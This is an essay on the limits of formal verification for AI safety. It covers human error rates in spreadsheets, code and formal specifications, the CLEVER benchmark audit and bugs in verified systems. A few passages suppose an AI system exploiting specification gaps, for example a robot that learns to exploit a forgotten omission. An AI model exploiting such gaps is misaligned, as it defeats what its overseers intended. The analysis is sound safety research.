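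A gap in the model can also cause an authoring error. If the model omits the moon, "strong radar return over the horizon" and "incoming missile" might describe the same events in it, and an author could write one for the other without noticing. Only someone who remembered the moon would see that the specification calls for false alarms.

Smith suspected that an author can never write down everything that matters, even for household goods. His example is a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its inside between 3 and 6 degrees. A machine could satisfy this contract while flinging projectiles across the kitchen, and a working refrigerator would violate the contract if someone unplugged it or put a running toaster inside. People reading a contract fill in such details from common sense, but a verifier works only with the formula and the model.

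### How a proved program failed

Binary search shows how one of these links can break while the others hold. It finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. In *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct and then tested it. About two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the program contained a bug. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it went unreported for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

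The program keeps track of two positions, low and high, which mark the part of the list still to search. It calculates the middle position like this, dropping any fraction:

mid = (low + high) / 2

Bentley stated that this line gives the average of the two positions, rounded down. That is true of whole numbers, which have no upper limit. But the standard Java integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647 (2³¹ − 1). If the sum of the two positions is larger than that, it wraps round and becomes negative.

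Suppose the list has 1.5 billion entries, numbered from 0, and the program is searching for one near the end. At first low is 0 and high is 1,499,999,999, so mid is 749,999,999. The entry comes later than that, so the program sets low to 750,000,000. The next sum of low and high should be 2,249,999,999, but this is too large, and the machine stores −2,044,967,297 instead. Half of that is about minus one billion, and the program tries to read the entry at that position. In Java it stops with an error, while in C the results are unpredictable.

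The failure requires a list of about a billion entries, which Bloch says was inconceivable in the 1980s, so testing unsurprisingly missed it. One repair is to calculate low + (high − low) / 2, where no intermediate result is larger than high. Bloch also suggested a repair for C and C++, but corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed out that the language standard did not guarantee it would work.

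The specification here correctly captured what users wanted, which was for the program to return a position where the entry occurs or report that it is absent. The proof that the program meets the specification also holds if integers have no upper limit. The error came from a difference between the idealised program and the machine, as Fetzer might have predicted. But better proofs can close this particular gap. A verifier that represents integers as 32-bit numbers will require a proof that low + high never gets too large, and for long lists no such proof exists.

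A mistake in the specification would have been harder to catch. The Java code that Bloch prints checks the middle entry first and stops as soon as it finds a match, so searching the list 5, 5, 5 for a 5 returns the second entry. This satisfies the specification, but it is wrong if the program's owner wanted the first entry, perhaps to find a customer's earliest payment. The error occurs even in a list of three, and no improvement in how the verifier represents numbers would reveal it.

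### Reliability without proof

By the 1990s, software clearly worked much better than the pessimists had expected, although programmers had proved hardly any of it correct. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) set out to explain this. He cited an analysis that attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only about ten of them to software errors.

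Most of Hoare's explanation is ordinary engineering. Experienced designers review each stage of a project, testers try hard to make the program fail, and programmers fix errors that turn up in use. Programmers also guard against mistakes they haven't found. Some large systems regularly scan their own data for implausible entries and reset them to safe values. Hoare reports that such scans have lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. He notes that a telephone exchange can tolerate the occasional lost record, but air traffic control could not.

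Formal methods helped indirectly, for example through type checking. When a programmer declares that a variable holds a whole number, the declaration works as a very small specification that the compiler can check automatically. This rules out only some mistakes, but programmers widely consider it useful, which is good evidence that a partial guarantee can be worth having even when nobody has specified the whole program.

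Hoare was puzzled that fixing bugs one at a time worked so well, since killing individual mosquitoes does nothing to control a swarm. He suggested that a few bugs cause failures immediately and the rest hardly ever do. Customers use even general-purpose software in very repetitive ways, so once programmers have fixed the errors on the well-used paths, the program rarely fails, though it may still contain a great many errors. Suppose users discover a hundred new ones a year, each so obscure that it would recur only once in 5,000 years. By Hoare's rough calculation, the program then contains about half a million of them.

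This history is the best reason to doubt that authoring errors must be disastrous, because it shows that people can live comfortably with enormous numbers of mistakes. However, the explanation depends on users who keep to common ways of using the software. An AI system that searches widely for better ways to reach its goal might constantly depart from them, and it could find exactly the error that no customer would meet in 5,000 years. Hoare was also writing mainly about errors in code. He called the move from requirements to specification the most crucial stage of a project, and thought that finding a single error there would justify all the effort.

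### The objections that remain

Proof checkers have answered the complaint that long proofs are unreadable, and projects such as seL4 have disproved the prediction that nobody would verify a working system. Fetzer's gap between program and machine remains, but engineers can narrow it by modelling more of the machine and testing the rest. Paulson notes that the bugs researchers found in CompCert, a verified C compiler, were in its unverified parts. Researchers have also found bugs in verified distributed systems. They have made no comparable advance on the informal step from requirement to formula, because a proof checker has no access to what the author meant.

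The argument about social processes now applies to specifications instead of proofs. De Millo and colleagues compared a program's specification to a theorem and observed that important theorems are usually simple to state. The four-colour theorem can be stated in one sentence, so thousands of people can understand what a machine-checked proof of it establishes. A specification that fills several volumes is as unreadable as the 20,000-line proof they mocked, and people still have to read it even if a machine checks the proof. Many people have used and criticised the definition of a sorted list, but only a handful may ever read the rules for one company's robot.

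## Human error rates in spreadsheets and code, and how errors grow with size

The argument against provable safety assumes that people make more mistakes as a specification gets longer. Researchers have measured this far more often for spreadsheets and computer programs than for formal specifications. A spreadsheet formula is a fair stand-in for a clause of a specification, because both are short statements in an exact language that take effect as written, even if the author meant something else.

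### Errors in spreadsheets

Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii, has collected much of the evidence. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets. On average they got 3.9 per cent of the cells wrong. People make errors at a similar rate, between one and five per hundred actions, when they write, calculate or program. An earlier review, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), covers experiments with about a thousand people and reports at least one error in 51 per cent of the finished spreadsheets, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

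Many of these errors came from leaving out something the task required. Such omissions made up 31 per cent of the errors in one experiment and 53 per cent in another. The share was higher in the second because the task described crews of two who worked three eight-hour days to build a wall, and participants often forgot to multiply by the number of people, days or hours. Panko considers this an anomaly caused by the wording, but real requirements can also pack several conditions into one sentence.

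Panko lists intensive inspections, mostly by commercial auditing firms, of 85 spreadsheets that organisations used. The inspections found errors in 94 per cent of them. The error rate per cell is less certain. Researchers long quoted an average of 5.2 per cent, but Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, point out that 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind that average came from a study that counted "issues" auditors had raised about first drafts, which the developers then revised an average of six times. Without that study, the average is 1.3 per cent, based on only 13 spreadsheets.

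Powell and his co-authors then ran their own audit of 50 working spreadsheets with 270,722 formulas. Trained auditors used two software tools to find suspicious cells and then read the remaining formulas. They judged 1.79 per cent of the formulas faulty, or 0.87 per cent excluding poor practice that did not produce a wrong result. Forty-three of the 50 spreadsheets contained at least one wrong result. About two-thirds of the spreadsheets had wrong results in fewer than 2 per cent of their formulas, while the worst had them in 17 per cent.

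The auditors could not talk to the people who had built the spreadsheets, so they sometimes had to accept a suspicious formula, and they could not tell whether a spreadsheet addressed the right problem. They classed only 7 of the 281 mistakes that gave wrong results as omissions, meaning formulas that relied on a blank cell. The low count is weak evidence of how often authors forget things, because an auditor who doesn't know what the author wanted cannot notice that a whole calculation is missing.

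Those 281 mistakes affected 2,353 cells, because people copy formulas. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) recommends counting a mistake once, in the cell where it first occurs. On that basis, Powell's audit found about one mistake per 960 formulas, although a fair comparison would also count each copied formula only once. The error rate per formula that someone wrote rather than copied is probably between this figure and the laboratory one.

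### How confident the authors were

In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), Panko describes asking 80 business students to build a two-year income statement for a company that sells slow cookers. Thirty-five worked alone and the rest in groups of three. Afterwards he asked them how likely their spreadsheet was to contain an error. Those working alone estimated 18 per cent on average, but 86 per cent of them had made one. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few without errors, well over half raised their hands.

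The groups of three did much better, with errors in 27 per cent of their spreadsheets, but they had expected 13 per cent. There were only 15 groups, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Professionals can be overconfident too. Panko cites an experiment by Brown and Gould in which nine highly experienced developers built three spreadsheets each. All nine made at least one error, and 63 per cent of the spreadsheets were wrong, yet on average the developers described themselves as "quite confident". An author's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a specification is right, and it may lead the author to stop checking too early.

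### Errors in code

Programmers usually report errors as defects per thousand lines of code, and the rate depends heavily on when and how they count. Panko cites four large collections of code inspections, covering about 10,000 inspections in total, in which inspectors reading the code found between 19 and 37 errors per thousand lines. Using four decades of measurements, Horner and Symons put the average at 10 to 20 observable errors per thousand lines, whatever the type of application.

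Lecture slides from Colorado State University (2025) list typical defect rates from the literature. A program has about 16 defects per thousand lines when its developers start testing individual units, and about 2 when they release it. Highly tested programs have about 0.33. The slides also list 0.1 for NASA's Space Shuttle software, but mark that figure as controversial.

The fall from 16 to 2 suggests that testing and repair remove most mistakes before release. However, counts made after release include only the mistakes that someone has run into. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), a post on a software measurement blog, notes that users report a fault only if their input triggers it, and that researchers have rarely studied how much the variety of input matters. Such a count would have missed the binary search bug in Java's standard library for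 about nine years.

### A simple model of growth

Suppose an author has a probability p of getting any one clause wrong, and that mistakes in different clauses are independent. The probability of getting a clause right is 1 − p, so the probability of getting all n clauses right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error probability per clause | 10 clauses | 100 clauses | 500 clauses |
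|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

An author who gets 99 clauses in 100 right will probably make at least one mistake in a specification of 100 clauses, and almost certainly in one of 500. The expected number of errors is the number of clauses times the error rate per clause, which is five for the longer specification. Keeping the chance of any error near 1 per cent at 100 clauses requires an error rate of about one in ten thousand clauses. If a clause is comparable to a line of code, that rate matches the disputed Space Shuttle figure. Powell's auditors found a rate of wrong results nearly ninety times higher in working spreadsheets.

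The model fits the spreadsheet evidence fairly well. The laboratory experiments in *Spreadsheet Errors* found cell error rates of at least 1 to 2 per cent. At those rates, the model predicts that between 22 and 64 per cent of spreadsheets with 25 to 50 cells will contain an error, and 51 per cent did. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) applies the same model to real spreadsheets, counting each distinct formula once, and gets error probabilities between 78 and 97 per cent, close to the results of field audits.

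The assumption that errors occur independently is less safe. Powell's 50 spreadsheets averaged about 5,400 formulas each. If each formula had an independent 0.87 per cent chance of giving a wrong result, practically no spreadsheet of that size would be free of wrong results, but seven of the 50 were. Some of those seven may have been small. Errors also cluster, because copying a faulty formula repeats its error and because some authors are more careful than others.

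Errors cluster in programs as well. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* found that a small number of modules, the units of a program, contained most of the faults in three successive telecommunications projects. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reports that in most of the projects it covers, all the identified faults were in 16 per cent of the modules, which made up only about 20 per cent of the code. *HEDF*, a proposal for forecasting defects from psychology, offers one explanation, which is that certain situations repeatedly trigger the same kinds of human error.

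When errors cluster, a specification is more likely to be error-free, but a flawed one contains more errors. Suppose 100 clauses cover ten subjects, with ten clauses on each. The author has a 1 per cent chance of misunderstanding each subject, and then gets all ten of its clauses wrong. Each clause still has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, but the chance of at least one error is 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the errors were independent. Each misunderstanding produces ten errors that are consistent with one another, so comparing the clauses won't reveal the mistake.

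### Errors per line and errors in total

The model also assumes p stays the same as a specification grows. Some early studies of code suggested it might fall. In a Fortran program of 90,000 lines, Basili and Perricone found 16.0 errors per thousand lines in modules of up to 50 lines, but only 6.4 in modules of more than 200. At those rates, longer modules would still have more errors in total, with an average of 0.8 in a 50-line module and 3.2 in a 500-line module.

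Part of the apparent fall in error density as modules grow comes from the way researchers plotted the data. El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000) explain in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* that dividing the number of errors by size and then plotting the result against size tends to produce a downward slope. If every module has two errors, however long it is, a 50-line module has 40 errors per thousand lines and a 500-line module has 4.

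Leaving out modules with no known errors exaggerates how steeply error density falls as modules get longer, because a 50-line module with even one error has at least 20 errors per thousand lines. When Basili and Perricone counted only the faulty modules, density fell from 65.0 errors per thousand lines in the shortest to 9.7 in the longest, according to Shape of Code's *Optimal function length* (2023), which re-examines several of these studies.

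Other researchers had proposed a best size for a module, with estimates ranging from 83 statements in one programming language to 877 lines in another. El-Emam's team studied three object-oriented systems, using four measures of size, and found that errors rose continuously with module size, with no threshold beyond which they rose sharply.

How fast errors increase with code size is unsettled. Shape of Code fitted curves to two of the older data sets and found that errors grew roughly as size to the power of 0.5 in one and 0.7 in the other, so a module ten times as long would have three to five times as many errors. Both data sets omit error-free modules, which probably makes the growth look slower than it is. By contrast, *Power-laws and the Conservation of Information in discrete token systems* (2012) reports that the published models show at least linear growth. The evidence that longer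 texts contain more errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they contain more errors per line.

### Errors between clauses

Some errors appear only when rules are combined. Suppose the owners of the warehouse robot add one rule that it must stop at once when the fire alarm sounds, and another that it must never stop in the fire exit. Each rule is sensible on its own, but if the alarm sounds while the robot is crossing the exit, it has to break one of them.

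A specification with n clauses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs in which such a conflict could arise, which is 45 pairs for 10 clauses, 4,950 for 100 and 124,750 for 500. If each pair has a 0.01 per cent chance of conflict, a 100-clause specification has about half a conflict on average, and a 500-clause specification has more than twelve. If each clause also has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error of its own, conflicts between clauses outnumber errors within them, on average, at just over 200 clauses.

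The pairwise count probably overstates the danger, because most pairs of clauses are unrelated. If each clause shares a subject with only five others, 100 clauses have 250 relevant pairs, and this number grows in proportion to the number of clauses. But three or more clauses can conflict even when every pair of them is compatible.

Evidence from code suggests that most errors are local. Shape of Code reproduces figures from a study of a large product written in assembly language, where 77 to 85 per cent of faults needed changes to only one module and 12 to 18 per cent needed changes to two. The number of modules changed is an imperfect measure of locality, since a change to one module can resolve a conflict between two. The robot's owners, for example, could repair their rules by letting it clear the exit before it stops. Malaiya and Denton's *Module Size Distribution and Defect Density*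 (2000) models errors from the connections between modules separately from those inside them, and suggests that merging small modules could reduce the total.

### From spreadsheets and code to specifications

Error rates may be higher in specifications than in spreadsheets or code because people writing specifications get less feedback. Someone who types a spreadsheet formula sees a number immediately, and a rent of minus three million dollars is easy to notice. Programmers can run their code. The measured error rates mostly describe mistakes that remained after this kind of feedback. A temporal formula produces no result for its author to inspect. The author can run a verifier on a design, but this is more likely to expose a rule that is too strong than one that is too weak.

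The notation may also be harder. Researchers surveyed by Greenman and colleagues got 28 per cent of their temporal formulas wrong, compared with 3.9 per cent of cells in Panko's laboratory studies. But the units differ, because each temporal formula involves several decisions. If a formula has five parts and its author has a 6 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, about 27 per cent of the formulas will contain a mistake. The difference in units could therefore account for much of the gap between logic and spreadsheets.

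At the same error rate, a specification much shorter than a program would contain fewer mistakes. If 1 per cent of clauses and lines contain a mistake, 100 clauses would have one on average and 10,000 lines of code would have 100. But each clause may govern far more of the system's behaviour than a line of code does, so a single mistake can matter more.

Expert authors should also do better, but probably not by much. Panko cites engineering tables in which people with more than six months' experience make, at best, half as many errors as novices. Similarly, in Greenman's survey, the students' error rate in writing formulas was less than twice the researchers'. In one spreadsheet experiment, students with at least 250 hours of development experience did not differ significantly from beginners. Halving p from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent still leaves a 39 per cent chance of at least one error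 in 100 clauses.

People who write safety specifications would presumably take more care than people who build office spreadsheets. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets in financial reporting, argues that everyone has a minimum error rate that working more carefully lowers only modestly. In the tables Panko cites, moderately high stress multiplies an experienced person's errors by five in work that requires diagnosis and decisions. Highly tested code has low error rates because people find and fix the mistakes, so those rates are not evidence that careful authors can avoid making them.

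Most errors may also be harmless. *Sarbanes-Oxley* reports that two heads of spreadsheet auditing businesses independently suggested that about 5 per cent of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". But the accounting firm KPMG found errors in 91 per cent of the 22 spreadsheets it checked, counting only those that would matter to decision-makers. The figures probably differ because the auditors set different thresholds for how serious an error had to be.

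*What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* cites a 1984 study by Adams, which found that a small share of the hidden faults in software causes most failures in use. It also describes a large system in which the modules with the most faults before release had almost none afterwards, which would make early fault counts a poor guide to later ones. However, FORRT's *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports two later studies in which the same modules tended to be faulty both before and after release.

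The practical meaning of the growth model could depend considerably on how serious the errors are. If a specification has 500 clauses, each clause has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error, and one error in a hundred is serious, then the specification will almost certainly contain errors, but the chance that any of them is serious is only about 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that an error's seriousness is fixed when the author makes it. But an omission such as the forgotten loading bay may become serious only once the robot learns to exploit it.

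## Errors found in published formal specifications

One study judged half of 161 short formal specifications wrong. Another spent months examining three large systems with machine-checked proofs and found two specification errors. The studies examined and counted different things, and part of the gap in their results comes from proofs filtering out mistakes.

### The CLEVER benchmark

*CLEVER* is a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn an English description of a small program into a formal specification, write the program, and prove the program correct. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) adapted 161 tasks from HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises, and wrote a reference specification for each in the proof checker Lean. The benchmark treats these specifications as the correct formal versions of the tasks. A model writes its own specification without seeing the reference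 and then has to prove that the two are logically equivalent.

Thakur and colleagues spent an average of 25 minutes writing each *CLEVER* specification and another 15 reviewing one another's work. The specifications are short, at 229 to about 1,390 characters according to the dataset page. Thakur and colleagues describe them as complete, and criticise an earlier benchmark whose machine-generated specifications accepted trivial programs, such as one that always returns zero.

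Task 72 asks whether a list of numbers reads the same in both directions and has a sum of at most w. Thakur and colleagues print two specifications for it. The first requires the answer to be "true" exactly when both conditions hold. They worried that a model could copy this line and use it as the program, so they recommend a second version with four clauses:

- if the answer is "true", the list reads the same in both directions
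- if the answer is "true", the sum is at most w
- if the list does not read the same in both directions, the answer is not "true"
- if the sum is more than w, the answer is not "true"

The last two clauses only restate the first two, and no clause requires the answer "true" when both conditions hold. A program that always answers "false" therefore satisfies the specification, whereas the version they rejected was correct.

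### The audit

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave all 161 tasks to three AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote its own specification and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference specification. An agent that found this impossible had to explain why, with an argument or a counterexample. It could conclude that the reference was wrong, that its own specification was wrong, or that both were reasonable readings of the English.

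Three runs of Claude, the strongest of the agents, produced the final verdicts after the researchers had inspected its work. Claude judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications "arguably erroneous". For another 65, it proved one of its own specifications equivalent to the reference. Of the rest, 13 had two defensible readings, one depended on a faulty helper definition, and two received no verdict.

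Two independent checks support the AI agent's judgement, which would otherwise warrant caution. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, which had no part in the final verdicts, between them flagged the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 faulty entries (the 80 specifications and the one with the bad helper) and in only 8 of the other 80. Sosso and colleagues also sent every finding to the CLEVER team, who reviewed them one by one and accepted them all. Their agreement is strong evidence because they had an obvious motive to contest a claim that half their references were wrong.

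The true number could be higher than 80. If an agent makes the same mistake as the reference, it can prove its version equivalent to the reference, and the error goes unnoticed. GPT-5.4 and Kimi did this three times, on specifications whose errors Claude had caught, but it is not known how often Claude did the same.

The errors had also distorted the benchmark's results. In the original evaluation, the best models completed only one of the 161 tasks from start to finish. Thakur and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard the tasks were, but models also fail a task when no program can satisfy its specification. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) had noted in *VERINA*, a paper on a rival benchmark, that CLEVER's scoring assumes a sound and complete reference specification.

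### Slips and misreadings

Sosso and colleagues had Claude sort the 80 flawed specifications by cause. Five had two causes, so the numbers below add up to 85.

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "And" confused with "if … then", and similar slips | 15 | No program is acceptable if an input is zero |
| Missing brackets | 12 | A program that always returns −1 passes |
| Lean's rules for arithmetic, list positions and types | 11 | Subtraction stops at zero, so negative values vanish |
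| Rule covers inputs it cannot handle | 7 | Malformed text counts as input, but no answer to it is acceptable |
| Condition that is trivially true | 5 | "Or" in place of "and" cancels the main requirement |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | The specification describes decrypting instead of encrypting |
| Missing or excessive constraint | 10 | A program may drop repeated elements |
| Missing special case | 4 | A list with one element wrongly gains a separator |

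The first five rows are slips in expressing an idea in Lean, and they affect 48 of the 80 specifications. Task 49 shows how the commonest slip works. The task is to calculate 2ⁿ modulo p, which is the remainder after dividing 2ⁿ by p. Division by zero has no remainder, so the author needs to set aside the case p = 0. In simplified form, the rule should be

p > 0 → result = 2ⁿ mod p

but the author wrote something equivalent to

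p > 0 ∧ result = 2ⁿ mod p

If n is 3 and p is 5, both rules require the result 3. If p is 0, the first rule allows any result, but the second requires p to be greater than 0, which is false whatever the program returns. A program must satisfy its specification on every input, so no program can satisfy the second rule. The author meant to state an assumption about the input but wrote it as a requirement on the program. Greenman and colleagues saw people make the same mistake when translating English into temporal logic, which was the most common source of errors in their surveys.

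The category includes more than this one error. Going by the auditors' one-line summaries, about six of the 15 specifications have "and" where the author needed "if", and others have the reverse. In task 84, the requirement that the output consist of binary digits is written as an "if" condition, so a program can avoid the rest of the rule by returning something that isn't binary. The missing half of task 72 also belongs in this category.

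Missing brackets can cause errors because Lean parses A ∧ B → C as (A ∧ B) → C. Suppose the intended formula was A ∧ (B → C), where A is the requirement that the output be as long as the input. If a program returns an output of the wrong length, A is false, which makes (A ∧ B) → C true, so the program satisfies the written specification despite violating this requirement.

Many of the errors have obvious effects. At least seven of the 80 specifications would accept a program that gave the same trivial answer to every input, such as an empty list, −1 or "false". Thakur and colleagues had criticised the earlier benchmark for this fault.

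Sosso and colleagues describe the 21 specifications with the wrong meaning as misinterpretations of the task. One specifies the smallest prime instead of the largest, and another uses the midpoint between two extremes instead of the median. Some of the 21 may be slips, because an author who understood the task could still have written an inequality backwards, and the audit does not show what each author was thinking.

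The researchers recommend automatically checking for the recurring Lean slips while authors write. The check would need to be fairly thorough, since an earlier study that tested the specifications on generated inputs flagged only 18 of the 161.

### Errors that survive a proof

The agents also wrote programs to satisfy the reference specifications and tried to prove the programs correct. This is the check a verification project would normally carry out, and it exposed only about half of the 81 flawed specifications. Claude identified 44, GPT-5.4 identified 41 and Kimi identified 39. For most of the rest, the agent wrote a program, proved that it met the flawed specification, and reported success.

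Proof attempts were particularly poor at exposing omissions. Claude proved a program correct for 13 of the 17 faulty entries with the kinds of error that make a specification too weak, but for only 21 of the other 64. Sosso and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they inferred the direction of each error from its type, but the pattern fits verifiers' tendency to expose requirements that are too strict and miss those that were left out.

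Thakur and colleagues had themselves supplied complete correctness proofs for four of the tasks, including task 72. The proof for task 72 succeeded because a sensible program does satisfy the specification, but it did not reveal that a program that always answers "false" would satisfy it too.

At the agents' detection rates, attempting a proof for every CLEVER task and repairing every specification the attempts exposed as wrong would still have left about a quarter of the 161 specifications wrong. Omissions would have made up a larger share of the remaining errors than of the original ones.

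### Thirteen tasks with two defensible readings

In 13 tasks, the agents' specifications differed from a reference that was not wrong. Two of these tasks involve filtering a list, and the English description does not specify whether the items must stay in their original order. Another involves finding a root of a polynomial. The reference accepts an approximate root, but the agents' specifications all required an exact one because the description does not mention approximation.

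When Claude received more precise instructions, with guidelines and worked examples, its specifications still matched about as few references as before. The researchers then asked it to write down every admissible reading of each of 105 tasks. It produced 290 specifications, of which 15 were equivalent to a reference.

About half of the disagreements the researchers catalogued concern how to handle edge cases, such as a negative number or an empty list. Two competent authors can write incompatible formulas for such inputs without either making an authoring error, as with the situations Galois's clients had never considered.

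It is not always clear whether a specification is wrong or reflects an unusual reading of the task. GPT-5.4 classified five of the 13 references as wrong. Task 27 asks for the case of each letter to be reversed, but the reference requires only that each output letter have the opposite case to the corresponding input letter, so "Hello" could become "qWXYZ". Sosso and colleagues call this an "uncommon but defensible reading" in one place and list it among the 80 errors in another.

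These borderline cases don't change the overall result much. All three agents found the reference at fault in 60 entries, so the error rate is above a third even on a strict count. Adding the 13 disputed tasks to the 80 would raise the rate to 58 per cent.

### Human and model errors compared

Claude's specifications contained different mistakes from the human ones. Claude rarely made slips in Lean, and most of its errors were missing constraints. On its first run, Claude judged its own specification to be at fault in 10 of the 161 tasks. With guidelines and examples, the number fell to two.

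This comparison between people and models is unfair. The CLEVER team reviewed the errors reported in its own specifications, while Claude judged its own and the researchers checked its reasoning. Later proof attempts exposed several errors that the comparison with the reference had missed. The other two agents also made more mistakes than Claude.

The difference in the kinds of errors may matter more than the difference in their number. An automatic check can look for a missing bracket because the formula looks wrong without it. A missing constraint leaves no visible sign in the formula, and proof attempts also tend to miss it.

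### Bugs in verified distributed systems

CLEVER's specifications describe exercises that nobody depends on. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied software closer to real engineering in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several servers and must keep their data consistent even when machines crash or messages are lost. The team read and tested the code of three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which range from 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

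Of the 16 bugs they found, two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and eleven in or around the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system.

The first specification error was an omission in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server should recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If a client asks the server to add 1 to a counter, a duplicated message should not add 2. IronFleet's program handled duplicates correctly, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable this protection, and the altered program still passed verification.

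IronFleet's developers agreed about the facts but did not accept that this was a bug. They said that they had known about the gap, that their definition of the consistency property did not cover repeated requests, and that another part of the system could handle those. They added a comment to the code. On their account, the specification matched their intent and so contained no authoring error, although it fell short of what Fonseca and colleagues thought users would expect.

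The second error was a slip in an example program for Chapar. A user uploads a photo and then publishes a post about it, and the program should check that anyone who can see the post can also see the photo. The author wrote "post" where the check needed "photo". The program therefore checked that the post was not empty, which could never fail because it had just established that the post said "Uploaded".

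The tool errors could make a proof meaningless even with a perfect specification. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's first message and ignored a later one reporting that the prover had crashed. The package also included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. Together, these faults could make the tool report that any program had passed verification, including one that asserted a falsehood.

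The eleven remaining bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's server crashed when a client's request didn't arrive in one piece. Verdi also erased its old backup before the new one was safely written, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Fonseca and colleagues define a specification to include its assumptions about the environment, so a broader count would include some of these bugs as specification errors.

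More recent disputes concern the same boundary between verified and unverified parts. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

Verification did work where Fonseca and colleagues most expected bugs. In more than eight months of searching, they found no mistakes in how the three verified systems carried out their protocols, the complex rules the servers follow to reach agreement. Users of four unverified systems had reported 12 such bugs in one year, though those systems were larger and had far more users.

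Fonseca and colleagues attribute this partly to redundancy. A verified component misbehaves only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier fails to catch it. IronFleet's specification did not mention repeated requests, but its programmers handled them anyway because they knew what such a server should do. An AI system trained only to satisfy a formula would lack this protection, because nothing else in its training would supply a requirement that the formula left out.

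### Why the counts differ

| | Temporal logic survey | CLEVER audit | Verified distributed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of task | One English sentence | A short program | Systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines |
| Authors | Researchers who had seen the logic before | Researchers building a benchmark | Researchers building and proving prototypes |
| What counted as an error | A formula that did not fit the sentence | A conflict with the task on any input | Anything that harmed the servers or weakened the guarantee |
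| Who judged | The examiners | AI agents, then the specifications' authors | The study's authors, then the developers |
| Result | 28% of formulas wrong | 50% of specifications wrong | Two specification errors in three systems |

CLEVER's 50 per cent error rate is closer to the survey's 28 per cent than it looks, because CLEVER's specifications are longer. If a typical specification involves ten separate decisions, an error rate of about 7 per cent per decision is enough to put at least one error in half of the specifications. Ten is a guess, but 7 per cent is close to the 6 per cent per part that would explain the survey's figure.

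The low count for distributed systems cannot be converted to an error rate per clause, because nobody reported how many clauses the three specifications contained. These specifications also had completed proofs, and the proof work would already have exposed many over-constraints. Both errors that remained were omissions, which is consistent with the errors that the CLEVER agents' proof attempts failed to catch.

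CLEVER may also have unusually many errors. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues ran several provers on programs and specifications from both CLEVER and VERINA. The provers exposed faults in 17 of 49 CLEVER entries and 6 of 189 VERINA entries, counting faulty programs as well as faulty specifications. Evidently, the rate at which human authors get short specifications wrong is not always as high as half, and it may depend on how they work.

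Safety engineers would work under different incentives. A benchmark needs many tasks, and an error in one of them hurts nobody. At 40 minutes each, CLEVER's 161 specifications took about 107 hours to write and review, roughly as long as Rozier's team spent preparing the inputs for one design for automated air traffic control. CLEVER also avoided formulas that a model could copy, which led to the error in task 72. A safety engineer would have no reason to avoid them. On the other hand, CLEVER formalised exercises that came with worked examples and that a competent programmer can understand in a minute. An engineer specifying acceptable behaviour for a household robot would have more time and more reason to be careful, but no such agreed account of what the formula should require.

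## The size and cost of specifications in large verification projects

Engineers who verify a real system have a strong reason to get the specification right, because a proof against the wrong one can waste years of work. The labour of proof has also discouraged them from specifying more than they need. AI can now produce some enormous proofs with far less human labour, which weakens both incentives, but people still have to decide whether the specification is right.

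### What seL4's proofs cover

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the part that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that verified it, puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and was 200,000 lines long. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the proof took about 20 person-years over four years. They estimate that this cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering, though less than full certification of high-assurance software.

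The original theorem is that the kernel's C code never does anything its abstract specification rules out. The abstract specification is meant to describe everything a user of the kernel can observe, including what happens when a request fails. The theorem implies, for example, that attackers cannot make the kernel run their own code by overfilling a buffer.

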